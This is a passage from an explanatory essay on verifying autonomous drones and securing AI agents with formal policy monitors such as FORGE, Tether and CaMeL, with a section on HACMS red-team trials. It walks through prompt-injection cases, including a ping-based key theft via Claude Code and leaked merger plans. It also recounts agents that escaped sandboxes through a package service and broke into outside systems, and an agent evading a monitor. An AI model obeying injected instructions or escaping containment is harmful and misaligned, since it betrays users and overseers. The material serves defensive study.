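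The usual response is to choose a set of images that matches the threat. For the printed sheet, the verifier can let the pixels inside a patch take any value and keep the rest fixed. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a colour image of 64 by 64 has only 300 free values, but it can be in 3,025 positions, each needing its own proof. Together the proofs would cover every pattern that fits in the patch, but not the whole descent, because the sheet's width in the image doubles each time the drone halves its height.

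For weather, Ghalan and colleagues used pairs of images. They trained four steering networks in a driving simulator, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and rendered each view in clear conditions and again in fog, at night or in low sun. A single number s then blends the two images:

x(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier now handles one unknown instead of thousands and checks every strength of the disturbance at once. The team based the acceptable steering error on the spare room in the lane. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side, which at 20 miles per hour allows a sustained steering error of about 0.84 degrees.

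Using the bounds, the team identified conditions that made a network trained only on clear images leave its lane, without driving it in those conditions. The bounds also showed that one network's worst error occurred when images were partly degraded, so testing only clear and fully degraded images would have missed it. The team describes its evidence of failures between test conditions as preliminary.

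Sets like these need testing too. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted to them much more strongly, so a proof using the formula would have been misleading. A blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like light fog either. A set can also contain realistic changes but cover only a tiny range of them. One of the competition's problem sets covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone drifting at 0.1 m/s travels in a ten-thousandth of a second.

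In my drone example, a proof about fog is better evidence of safety than of security, because an attacker can wait for fog and add a printed sheet, which the proof doesn't cover. Each set of inputs also starts from an image whose correct answer somebody already knows, so no such set helps with an object unlike anything in the training images.

### Simplex and shielding

Because these proofs cover so little of what an attacker can do, engineers often leave the network unverified and limit the harm it can cause. The Simplex architecture does this with three components: a complex controller that normally runs the vehicle, a simple verified safety controller, and a verified decision module that switches between them.

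On the drone, the complex controller might be a learned planner, and the safety controller might simply brake. The decision module accepts the planner's commands only while the drone is in a recoverable state, meaning that the safety controller can keep it safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding a margin for how far the state can change in one time step. The original braking rule already includes such a margin. At 20 m/s, the planner may accelerate if the gap exceeds 27.51 metres; otherwise, the safety controller brakes. The proof makes no assumptions about the planner, so engineers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

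A switching rule worked out in advance needs little computing power but may be overcautious. The alternative, proving during the flight that each command is safe, takes more computing time (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026).

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee also requires the safety controller and decision module to run correctly in every control cycle. Unless they are protected, an attacker who takes over the planner could stop them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs both on a separate processing unit and monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the vehicle's physical state. On the delivery drone, both could run as native seL4 components with their own time slots.

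Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions. A policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each situation, and a shield is a monitor that removes unsafe actions from the policy's options. Engineers can derive the shield from a formula they have already proved. In an example from Fulton and colleagues, a car approaching a stop sign may always brake, but may accelerate only when an inequality like the drone's holds. The policy can still learn goals that the formula doesn't mention, such as saving energy. The team also tried penalising a policy during training whenever it proposed a blocked action, but the penalty made the policy perform worse and didn't steer it away from unsafe states. Similar monitors can check the actions of language-model agents.

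### When the switch uses the corrupted sensor

A Simplex design also fails under the false rangefinder reading that defeated the original braking rule, 30 metres when the true gap is 25. The decision module relies on the same reading and lets the planner accelerate, as would a shield based on the same formula. The drone can then no longer stop in time, although the decision module, the shield and the safety controller have all met their specifications.

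The same thing can happen on landing. A shield might forbid the drone to descend while a person is within three metres of the landing point, but that rule won't block the descent if the perception network misses the child. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their system locates objects by comparing the image with stored templates, and they don't show how to make that step robust.

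Simplex designs often give both controllers the same sensor data, as does the drone design in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). This is reasonable when the threat is a bug in the complex controller, but not when it is a false sensor reading. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power, processors and communication among the things that a safety case for a Simplex system must analyse.

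The attack also works in reverse. A reading that is too short makes the safety controller take over unnecessarily. An attacker could use this to keep the drone hovering until its battery runs low and it has to land nearby.

Giving the decision module a second sensor helps, but the result depends on how the module combines the readings. The table assumes that a camera and a rangefinder both estimate the gap, and that the planner may propose anything.

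| Distance the decision module uses | Sensors to fool for a crash | Sensors to fool for a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's estimate | Camera | Camera |
| Rangefinder's reading | Rangefinder | Rangefinder |
| Smaller of the two | Both | Either |
| Larger of the two | Either | Both |

The smaller of the two sensor readings is the better choice for a drone that can hover safely, because a needless stop usually only delays a parcel. But this choice makes it easier for an attacker to stop the drone, and it prevents crashes only if no single attack can fool both sensors.

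A rangefinder can't recognise a child, so the landing rule needs a different solution. The engineers could require a laser scan to show that the landing spot is flat to within ten centimetres before the drone descends. This rule doesn't depend on recognising anything, so it would also protect dogs and garden chairs, but the drone would not land in long grass. A printed pattern on the lawn would no longer be enough for an attacker, who would also have to falsify the laser scan.

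## Enforcing proved policies on AI agents

A monitor that blocks a controller's unsafe actions can also block unsafe actions by a program that acts through a computer. The delivery company's dispatcher might be an AI agent, a language model that reads customers' emails, looks up landing sites on the web and schedules the drone's flights. The agent's commands carry the ground station's signature, so the drone accepts them as authentic. An attacker who influences the agent therefore gains the powers of an authorised user without stealing a key.

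### How prompt injection redirects an agent

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a message, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request. That software then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before writing more. The context combines the operator's instructions, customers' emails and the contents of web pages in a single stream of text.

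In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A web page might contain an instruction for any visiting agent to email its customer list to an "auditor". The model may obey because nothing in its input reliably separates the operator's words from the attacker's. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, which makes the attacks less successful. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, points out that persistent attackers have kept finding ways around this training. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing a formal policy outside the model.

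To support this, the paper analyses eleven real attacks. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys and send them to an attacker with the `ping` command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but `ping` was mistakenly exempt. `ping` looks up a site's address before contacting it, and the attacker received the keys as part of the name being looked up. A better-trained model might have refused, but a rule that no secret key may reach the network would have stopped the theft even if the model had cooperated fully with the attacker. The rule would work equally well against a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

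### What a monitor can enforce

A reference monitor checks every security-relevant action against a policy before the action takes effect. The untrusted program must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and the monitor should be small enough to verify. Its role for an agent is roughly that of the decision module in a Simplex design for a vehicle. A separate seL4 component would be a good place to run it.

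Checking every action is difficult when an agent can use general-purpose software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation had no direct internet access but could download software packages through a shared service. The agents used the service to make arbitrary internet requests and to communicate with each other across separate sandboxes. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider directed them. The paper attributes the incident to the package service, which was an unguarded route through the boundary, and rejects the view, held by some people, that such incidents show no monitor can contain a capable model. This diagnosis is fair, but finding every such route in a large computer system is very hard.

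Even a monitor with no gaps can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run. Fred Schneider showed this in 2000, and Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tether* that it limits their own system. A run breaks a safety property at a definite moment, so the monitor can block the action that would break it. The monitor can't enforce a policy such as "the agent eventually answers every customer" because no run breaks it at a definite moment. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still reply.

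A monitor also cannot enforce secrecy, because noninterference compares two runs and a monitor observes only one. Designers therefore approximate it by labeling data and assuming that anything the agent writes may depend on everything it has read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, a system that gives data a confidentiality label, public or private, and an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data, the result is private if any input is private and untrusted if any input is untrusted. A finer scheme replaces "private" with a list of permitted readers. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

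### A stolen customer list, step by step

Suppose the company forbids its dispatcher to send outsiders anything that depends on both private data and untrusted content. The operator asks the agent to check tomorrow's landing sites for closures.

| Event | Labels on the agent's context afterwards | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gives the task | Public, trusted | None needed |
| e1: the agent reads the customer file | Private, trusted | Allow |
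| e2: the agent opens a park's web page, which contains hidden instructions | Private, untrusted | Allow |
| e3: the agent tries to email the customer list to the "auditor" | Private, untrusted | Block |

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules like this one in Datalog, a language for database queries. In a Datalog rule, the statement on the left holds if everything on the right does. For the dispatcher, the rules could be:

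```
Private(x)   :- CustomerFile(x).
Private(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).
Untrusted(x) :- WebPage(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Deny(x)      :- SendsOutside(x), Private(x), Untrusted(x).
```

The monitor records that e1 is a customer file, that e2 is a web page, and that e3 sends data outside and depends on both. It derives Private(e1) and then Private(e3) from the first two rules, and Untrusted(e2) and Untrusted(e3) from the next two. The last rule then gives Deny(e3), so the email is not sent. This result doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack, and it would be the same if the model had opened the web page first.

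If the agent had not opened the page, the monitor would have let the same email through. *Flowsh*, a 2026 paper on a command shell for AI agents, explains that such rules are meant to let private data leave only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. The rule therefore doesn't prevent an honest mistake, such as sending the list to the wrong supplier. A stricter rule could require that every recipient be permitted to read the data.

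### FORGE and the conditions of its guarantee

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, attaches to the functions through which an agent calls tools and makes web requests. It keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and evaluates the Datalog rules before each action. Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts, so the monitor can't loop forever. In a test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

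Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny never happens, provided that FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers and that the facts it records accurately describe the events and their dependencies. An agent that opens a network connection through a library FORGE doesn't monitor breaks the first condition. The second can fail if a tool starts several tasks at once and the monitor makes a decision before all their messages reach the graph. An extra dependency in the graph may cause a needless block, while a missing one may let an attack through.

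In one case study, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, had access to classified files. A document contained an instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent's own instructions prohibited leaks, but it sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none and still completed its ordinary task every time. Five trials of one attack are little evidence of how often attacks succeed in general, but they show that a written instruction can fail to prevent a leak.

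Other case studies used rules about the order of events. In a drug-safety system with five agents, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with it they made none. Their final answers were correct in every trial, with or without FORGE. In another case study, a coding agent could publish its work only if a security scan had passed after each edit. In Palumbo and colleagues' example, this rule forced the agent to find and repair a database vulnerability it had just introduced.

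### Proving that no sequence of actions reaches a bad state

FORGE enforces whatever rules it receives, but a long list of rules can contain an unnoticed gap. Tether addresses this by letting engineers prove what a policy achieves.

Tether monitors agents that run commands on a computer, where the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before. Suppose the dispatcher uploads `report.txt`, copies the customer file over it and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether blocks the second because the copy gave `report.txt` the customer file's label. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a temporary layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

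The policy's state consists of the label on the agent's context, the agent's privileges and a label for each file. Every permitted action updates the state by a fixed rule, and a blocked action leaves it unchanged. If S₀ is the starting state, the theorem to prove is:

for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ: state(S₀, a₁, …, aₙ) is not bad

One example of a provable property is that secret data never enters the agent's context. The proof assumes that the context contains no secret data at the start. Data can enter the context only when the agent reads a file or receives data from the network, and the policy denies both actions when the data is secret. Each permitted action therefore preserves the property, and so does any sequence of permitted actions. The proof makes no assumption about how the model chooses its actions, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model.

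Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write such proofs and the theorem prover Lean to check them. They proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. For comparison, they ran Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model judges each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Ordinary runs blocked, of 1,590 |
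|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether models every action. The team also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so results on unfamiliar tasks would probably be worse. Because attacks are rare, blocking even 4.7% of ordinary runs is a lot. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would block about 47 ordinary runs for each harmful one.

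The theorem concerns abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Nobody has proved that Tether correctly translates a command's system requests into those actions, and errors in this translation caused its failures in testing. An AI agent trying to evade an early version succeeded in 40% of its attempts. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The success rate fell to zero over three versions as the team repaired the translation.

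### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes the agent so that hostile text never reaches the model that makes decisions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *CaMeLoT*. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and records where each value came from and who may read it.

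For the dispatcher, the program might fetch the park's web page, ask the quarantined model whether the park is open, and schedule the flight if the answer is yes. The hidden instruction can't add a step that sends an email, but it can make the quarantined model return a false answer. If the program took an email address from the page, the attacker could substitute their own. CaMeL therefore also checks each tool call against a policy, which could forbid sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

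CaMeL and FIDES trust the planning model (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026), whereas FORGE and Tether don't. Trusting the planner is reasonable against prompt injection, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, but less so if the planner itself might be misaligned.

Labels in CaMeL can also miss a leak. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private file mentions a lawsuit. Otherwise, the program skips the change and `urgent` keeps its public label, yet anyone who receives "no" learns that the file doesn't mention a lawsuit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this problem of untaken branches. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but it covers only one fixed way of running an agent, not arbitrary programs that a model writes.

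Because a CaMeL plan is a program, a model checker can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite set of states and checks it against temporal-logic rules, such as never sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan. Because the plan contains every path the run could take, CaMeLoT can also check properties that a monitor can't enforce, such as that an agent eventually closes every support ticket it opens. *SPA* (2026) extends the design to agents that keep data between requests, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to groups of agents.

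Planning everything in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for agents that call well-defined tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen. An attacker could still choose among the branches, which the paper calls branch steering. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like one can make the agent click through to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's checks on data because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to.

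### When the facts are uncertain

The Datalog rules treat "this document is private" as either true or false, but a company may have only a detector that is usually right. Suppose an email passes through two detectors before it leaves. The first misses 2% of private documents and the second misses 3%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of private documents, or 60 in 100,000. But both detectors may have trouble with the same documents, such as handwritten notes. In the worst case, the second misses everything the first misses, and 2,000 in 100,000 get through. Without knowing how the mistakes are related, the company can rely only on the smaller of the two rates:

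P(both miss) ≤ min(0.02, 0.03) = 2%

The second detector might help a great deal, but the company can't count on it.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agent's whole run. In its example, a file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, and a tool that removes sensitive data fails 10% of the time. The agent merges the cleaned file with another that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, then sends the result to an outside company. The chance that the cleaned file is still sensitive is at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 10%, and adding the second file's 20% gives a bound of 30% for the merged file. A monitor that assumed independence would calculate 27.2%, so if it blocked at 30%, it would let the agent send the file.

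Calculating the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The new method instead calculates an upper bound from single facts and pairs of facts. This bound is never below the true worst case, and calculating it took a fifth to a third of a second on average in two benchmarks of agent behaviour. On one benchmark, the method caught every action whose worst-case risk exceeded 50%, while a monitor that first rounded each probability to true or false caught only 70% of them. The tests used random numbers for the detectors' error rates, so they evaluate the calculation rather than any real detector.

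The bounds also rise quickly. If an agent merges 50 documents, each with a 2% chance of containing private data, the worst-case bound is 100%, and the monitor would block the result under any limit below 100%.

The assumption that attackers can't cause a detector to fail is a more serious problem for security. A 2% miss rate on ordinary documents offers little protection if an attacker can rewrite a document until the detector misses it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and suggest using detectors only on trusted data, or training them to resist manipulation. Both are difficult for an agent that has to read emails from strangers.

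### Translating instructions into rules

Most companies write their policies in ordinary language, and few of their employees know Datalog. A language model can translate, but the result may be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the instruction is "Never send customer data or flight plans outside the company", and the model writes:

```
Deny(x) :- SendsOutside(x), CustomerData(x), FlightPlan(x).
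```

This rule blocks only emails that contain both. Automatic checks for invalid Datalog, contradictions and rules that never block anything would pass it. Asking a solver for a permitted email that contains customer data would expose the mistake.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each instruction has a rule and that each rule comes from an instruction. CaMeLoT limits the possible errors by making the model choose from a fixed list of requirement types. But some words have no agreed formal meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives "sensitive" and "harmful" as examples and treats reliable translation of instructions into rules as an open research problem. The translation must also exclude outside text, because an attacker could use it to influence the policy.

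Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for medical agents into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. One language model wrote the Cedar rules, ordinary software checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether they matched the policy's text. The Cedar version covered more of the original rules than an earlier team, which had coded 23 of them by hand.

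When Mondl and colleagues applied the policy to recorded runs of ordinary tasks, it blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a patient's record. They take the high rate as a sign of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the policy makes the agent useless for updating records, and they didn't measure usefulness. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so many of its agents may never have been told to do either.

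### The cost in usefulness and the harm that remains

The rule that protected the dispatcher's customer list also blocks some legitimate emails. If the park really is closed, the agent can't email a customer to explain the delay, because the message depends on both the private customer file and an untrusted web page.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this kind of drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with and without prompt injections. Their agent used GPT-4o, an older model. In every configuration below, the software also repeated the user's request after each tool result, which is itself a simple defence.

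| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model selects which tools to permit | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules about each action's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with FIDES's information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The information-flow rules block every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, which prevents it from doing most of its work. The origin rules allow or block each action separately, based on whether the user requested it and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. They would let the dispatcher email the customer, because the operator wanted customers informed and the address came from the company's own file.

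Letting a language model select the tools looks like a good compromise in this table, but the attacks were a standard set that didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to cause harm using only the permitted tools. The filter may still be sensible for a low-risk agent, but the stricter rules suit a dispatcher that controls aircraft better, at least for the tools that schedule flights.

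An agent can cause harm without breaking any rule. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. They estimate that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other require a judgement about content, which a formal monitor can't make. AgentDojo counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked the harmful tool calls. Excluding those attacks, 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded, all through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check.

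The dispatcher has the same weakness. A hostile web page could lead it to email customers that they must pay a small fee on a fraudulent website before the drone can land. The operator asked for the email, it goes to the right people, and no private data reaches anyone else, so the rules about origin permit it. If the company limited these emails to a fixed template with a place and a date, an attacker could still announce a false closure but couldn't ask anyone for money.

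## Testing the verified system by attacking it

The delivery drone's proofs rule out every attack that fits their assumptions. But some of those assumptions may be false, the list of properties may be incomplete, and much of the software has no proof. A red team, a group of specialists who attack a system to evaluate it, can look for problems in all three areas.

Compiler testing suggests where bugs in verified systems tend to be. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the tool Csmith found 325 bugs in various C compilers by testing them with random programs. Some were in the verified compiler CompCert, in its unverified front end and in the hardware model, which the proof assumed was correct. Six years of processor time exposed no errors in CompCert's verified middle part, although every other compiler in the study had bugs in the corresponding part.

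### Planning an attack on the drone

The red team should first attack the drone as it was before the verification work. Without this baseline, a failed attack on the verified version might only mean that the red team isn't very good. The engineers and the red team also agree in advance on how much time and access the red team gets and what counts as success. Success might mean reading the signing key or changing a motor command. Crashing the video-streaming program wouldn't count, because the attacker can already control it under the attacker model.

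The red team then gets the source code, the design, the proofs and the list of assumptions. A real attacker might spend years reconstructing this information, so a six-week test without it would mostly measure how well the company keeps it secret. The team can also use the assumptions to decide where to start. For example, the seL4 proofs depend on the assumption that no device misuses direct memory access, so the camera hardware is an obvious first target.

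Some attacks should start inside a component. For example, it is better to give the red team administrator rights on the streaming program's Linux system from the beginning. Otherwise, the team might spend all six weeks looking for a way in and never test what an attacker could do from there. Someone should also check that the drone still delivers parcels, because a drone that ignores every command would be very hard to hijack but useless.

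Each successful attack needs an explanation, because the right repair depends on what was wrong.

| Successful attack | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying yesterday's "descend" command after a battery change | A false assumption, that the drone remembers its command counter | Keep the counter in permanent memory and test that it survives |
| Opening the parachute during a climb with a correctly signed command | A missing property | Add the parachute rule and enforce it |
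| Taking over the flight computer through a bug in the satellite receiver's driver | Unverified code | Isolate, rewrite or verify the driver |

When one property is missing, others usually are too. If nobody wrote a rule for the parachute, there may also be no rule for the command that stops the motors. An attack that fits none of the rows would suggest an error in a proof tool, which would cast doubt on everything else the tool had proved.

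### The HACMS trials

The best-documented trials of this kind are those of the HACMS quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird. The red team had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also took part in design meetings. Physical attacks were out of scope, and the programme assumed the hardware was correct.

The red team first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter. Cofer and colleagues report that the team compromised the Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. Klein and colleagues write that the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such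 attacks (DARPA's *HACMS*).

The red team received the first rebuilt quadcopter 16 months into the programme. The researchers had proved that its software was memory-safe and that it dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team tried for six weeks to disrupt it by radio and failed, and a penetration tester at DARPA called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". But it had less software to attack than a finished product, because about a fifth of the satellite waypoint navigation was missing and the researchers had not yet added the Linux-based camera software.

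In the next phase, both aircraft ran camera software in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* dates the quadcopter's version to August 2015. The red team again failed to break in remotely, but this time it also had root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition, which gave it control of the camera software. In six weeks, it found no way to leave the partition or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in flight. The camera software failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying.

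DARPA overstates the guarantee when it says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the partition. The Linux partition had low-level drivers for the camera and WiFi hardware, so the red team might have escaped through direct memory access, or through gaps that then remained in the proofs for hypervisor mode, without contradicting a theorem. The red team's failure to escape is therefore useful evidence about the parts of the system that had no mathematical guarantee.

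In February 2017, the Little Bird flew around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with malicious software on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks from the final flights. In one, the attackers plugged a compromised maintenance device into the USB socket that normally holds the flight-log drive. A virus on the device tried to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. In the other, which represented an attack by a dishonest supplier, malware in the camera software tried to change the waypoints and send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The final software stopped both attacks. It included a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside its permitted area.

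Klein and colleagues write that the helicopter flew itself and that the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA writes that two test pilots were at the controls, but the two accounts may describe different flights.

The quadcopter also had a final demonstration, in which attackers took complete control of a version with the old software, then tried the same attacks on the verified version, which finished its mission. This is weaker evidence than the six-week assessments because the verified version only had to withstand attacks prepared for the old one.

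In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nobody succeeded. The hackers could do anything to the camera software, but safety regulations kept the quadcopter from flying. Gernot (2021), one of seL4's developers, wrote to the kernel's mailing list that it had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". Neither account gives how many people tried, how skilled they were or how long they spent. Anyone with a valuable new attack also had little reason to reveal it at a convention.

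### "Most forms of attack"

Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which calls the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. This is high praise from a team whose job was to break in, though "most" does not rule out attacks that would have worked. In the verified components it assessed in the last phase, the red team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation.

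Public descriptions were less careful. WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* called key parts of the Little Bird's computer system "unhackable with existing technology", and Air & Space Forces Magazine called the quadcopter's software "unhackable" after DEF CON. At a briefing covered in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker".

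That claim is true only for the kinds of vulnerability the proofs cover. These don't include the harmful but authentic commands that Amorim and colleagues describe. Such a command could not count as a successful attack in the trials either, because the HACMS requirements allowed it.

Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, makes a more modest claim. "A skilled, well-resourced adversary can probably still break in," she says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, but formal methods make a system much harder to hack and give its defenders more time. The trials support her claim well. If the red team worked 40 hours a week, it spent 240 hours failing to do what had taken it at most an hour on the original Little Bird.

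Even that comparison is a little generous, because the later assessments covered only the re-engineered software. That eventually included all of the quadcopter's software, but only most of the Little Bird's. A real attacker could concentrate on the rest.

### Which change made the difference?

The trials don't show how much of the improvement came from proof, because the engineers changed several things at once. They divided the software into isolated parts, rewrote critical code in Ivory, authenticated the radio link and replaced the mission computer's operating system. Some of these changes would have helped without any proof. For example, the original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so ordinary encryption and authentication would have stopped the simplest way to hijack it.

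The red team also helped improve the system it was testing. Cofer and colleagues describe its members as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the engineers could fix them in the next version. This is a sensible way to build a secure aircraft, but some of the improvement may have come from ordinary testing and repair rather than formal methods.

The quadcopter resisted six weeks of radio attacks before it ran seL4, so seL4 can't explain that result. Authentication, Ivory and the small number of message types that the quadcopter accepted are more likely causes. The red team seriously tested isolation only when it got root access to the Linux partition.

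A better experiment would give equally skilled red teams several versions of the same aircraft. One might have the new architecture on an unverified microkernel, and another might have all the HACMS changes. If both survived six weeks of attack, the experiment would have shown no benefit from the proofs, though they might still matter against an attacker with two years. Building the extra versions would be expensive, which is probably why nobody ran this experiment for HACMS.

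The compiler study is a fairer comparison, because CompCert went through the same kind of random testing as its unverified competitors. But CompCert optimises code only lightly, which creates fewer opportunities for bugs.

### No successes in 30 attempts

Suppose a red team tries 30 attacks on the delivery drone and they all fail. If each attack independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

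(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

With a higher p, 30 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, here 10%, so lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

HACMS had far fewer trials, with at most six assessments after the baseline (two aircraft over three phases). Treating them as independent trials of a single unchanged system would give an upper bound of 39%.

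But the formula doesn't really apply to red teams, because it assumes random, independent trials, whereas attackers choose what to do. If only one 32-bit value triggers a bug in a packet reader, p is tiny in random trials but 1 for an attacker who knows the value. The 30 failures give an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed, but the next attacker may try something different.

Attempts by one team are also far from independent. Suppose a fifth of all skilled teams know a technique that defeats the drone. If the company hires one team at random, there is an 80% chance that the team doesn't know the technique, in which case its 30th attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first. If the company hires 30 teams at random, the chance that none knows it is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Failed attempts by 30 separate teams would therefore be much stronger evidence of security than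 30 failed attempts by one team.

Even 30 teams would represent only the kind of team the company can hire, working for as long as it pays them. They wouldn't represent an intelligence agency with three years and a copy of the drone.

### The Reaper and the Accelerator

DARPA has since started trials on systems already in military use. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes jointly funded projects of about 24 months that assess resilience, cost, time and the expertise needed. Each project includes red team assessments before and after the formal-methods work (MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity*). The first Capstone is on the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone. DARPA planned three more, with the Army, the Navy, and a joint NASA and Space Force team.

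Unlike HACMS, the Reaper project needs tools that work on existing code. Fisher and colleagues had advised against this, since people then have to work out the required properties from old code and documentation. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes tools that generate models of the software's behaviour from its code. This saves a lot of work, but such a model describes what the software does, including its mistakes, so someone still has to decide what the software should do.

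The Air Force planned to analyse past versions of the Reaper's software first, to show that the tools find more flaws than conventional testing. Engineers already know about some of the flaws in these versions, so they can check whether the tools find them. The second red team assessment is the more important result, though, because finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make the drone much harder to hack when an attacker may need only one that remains.

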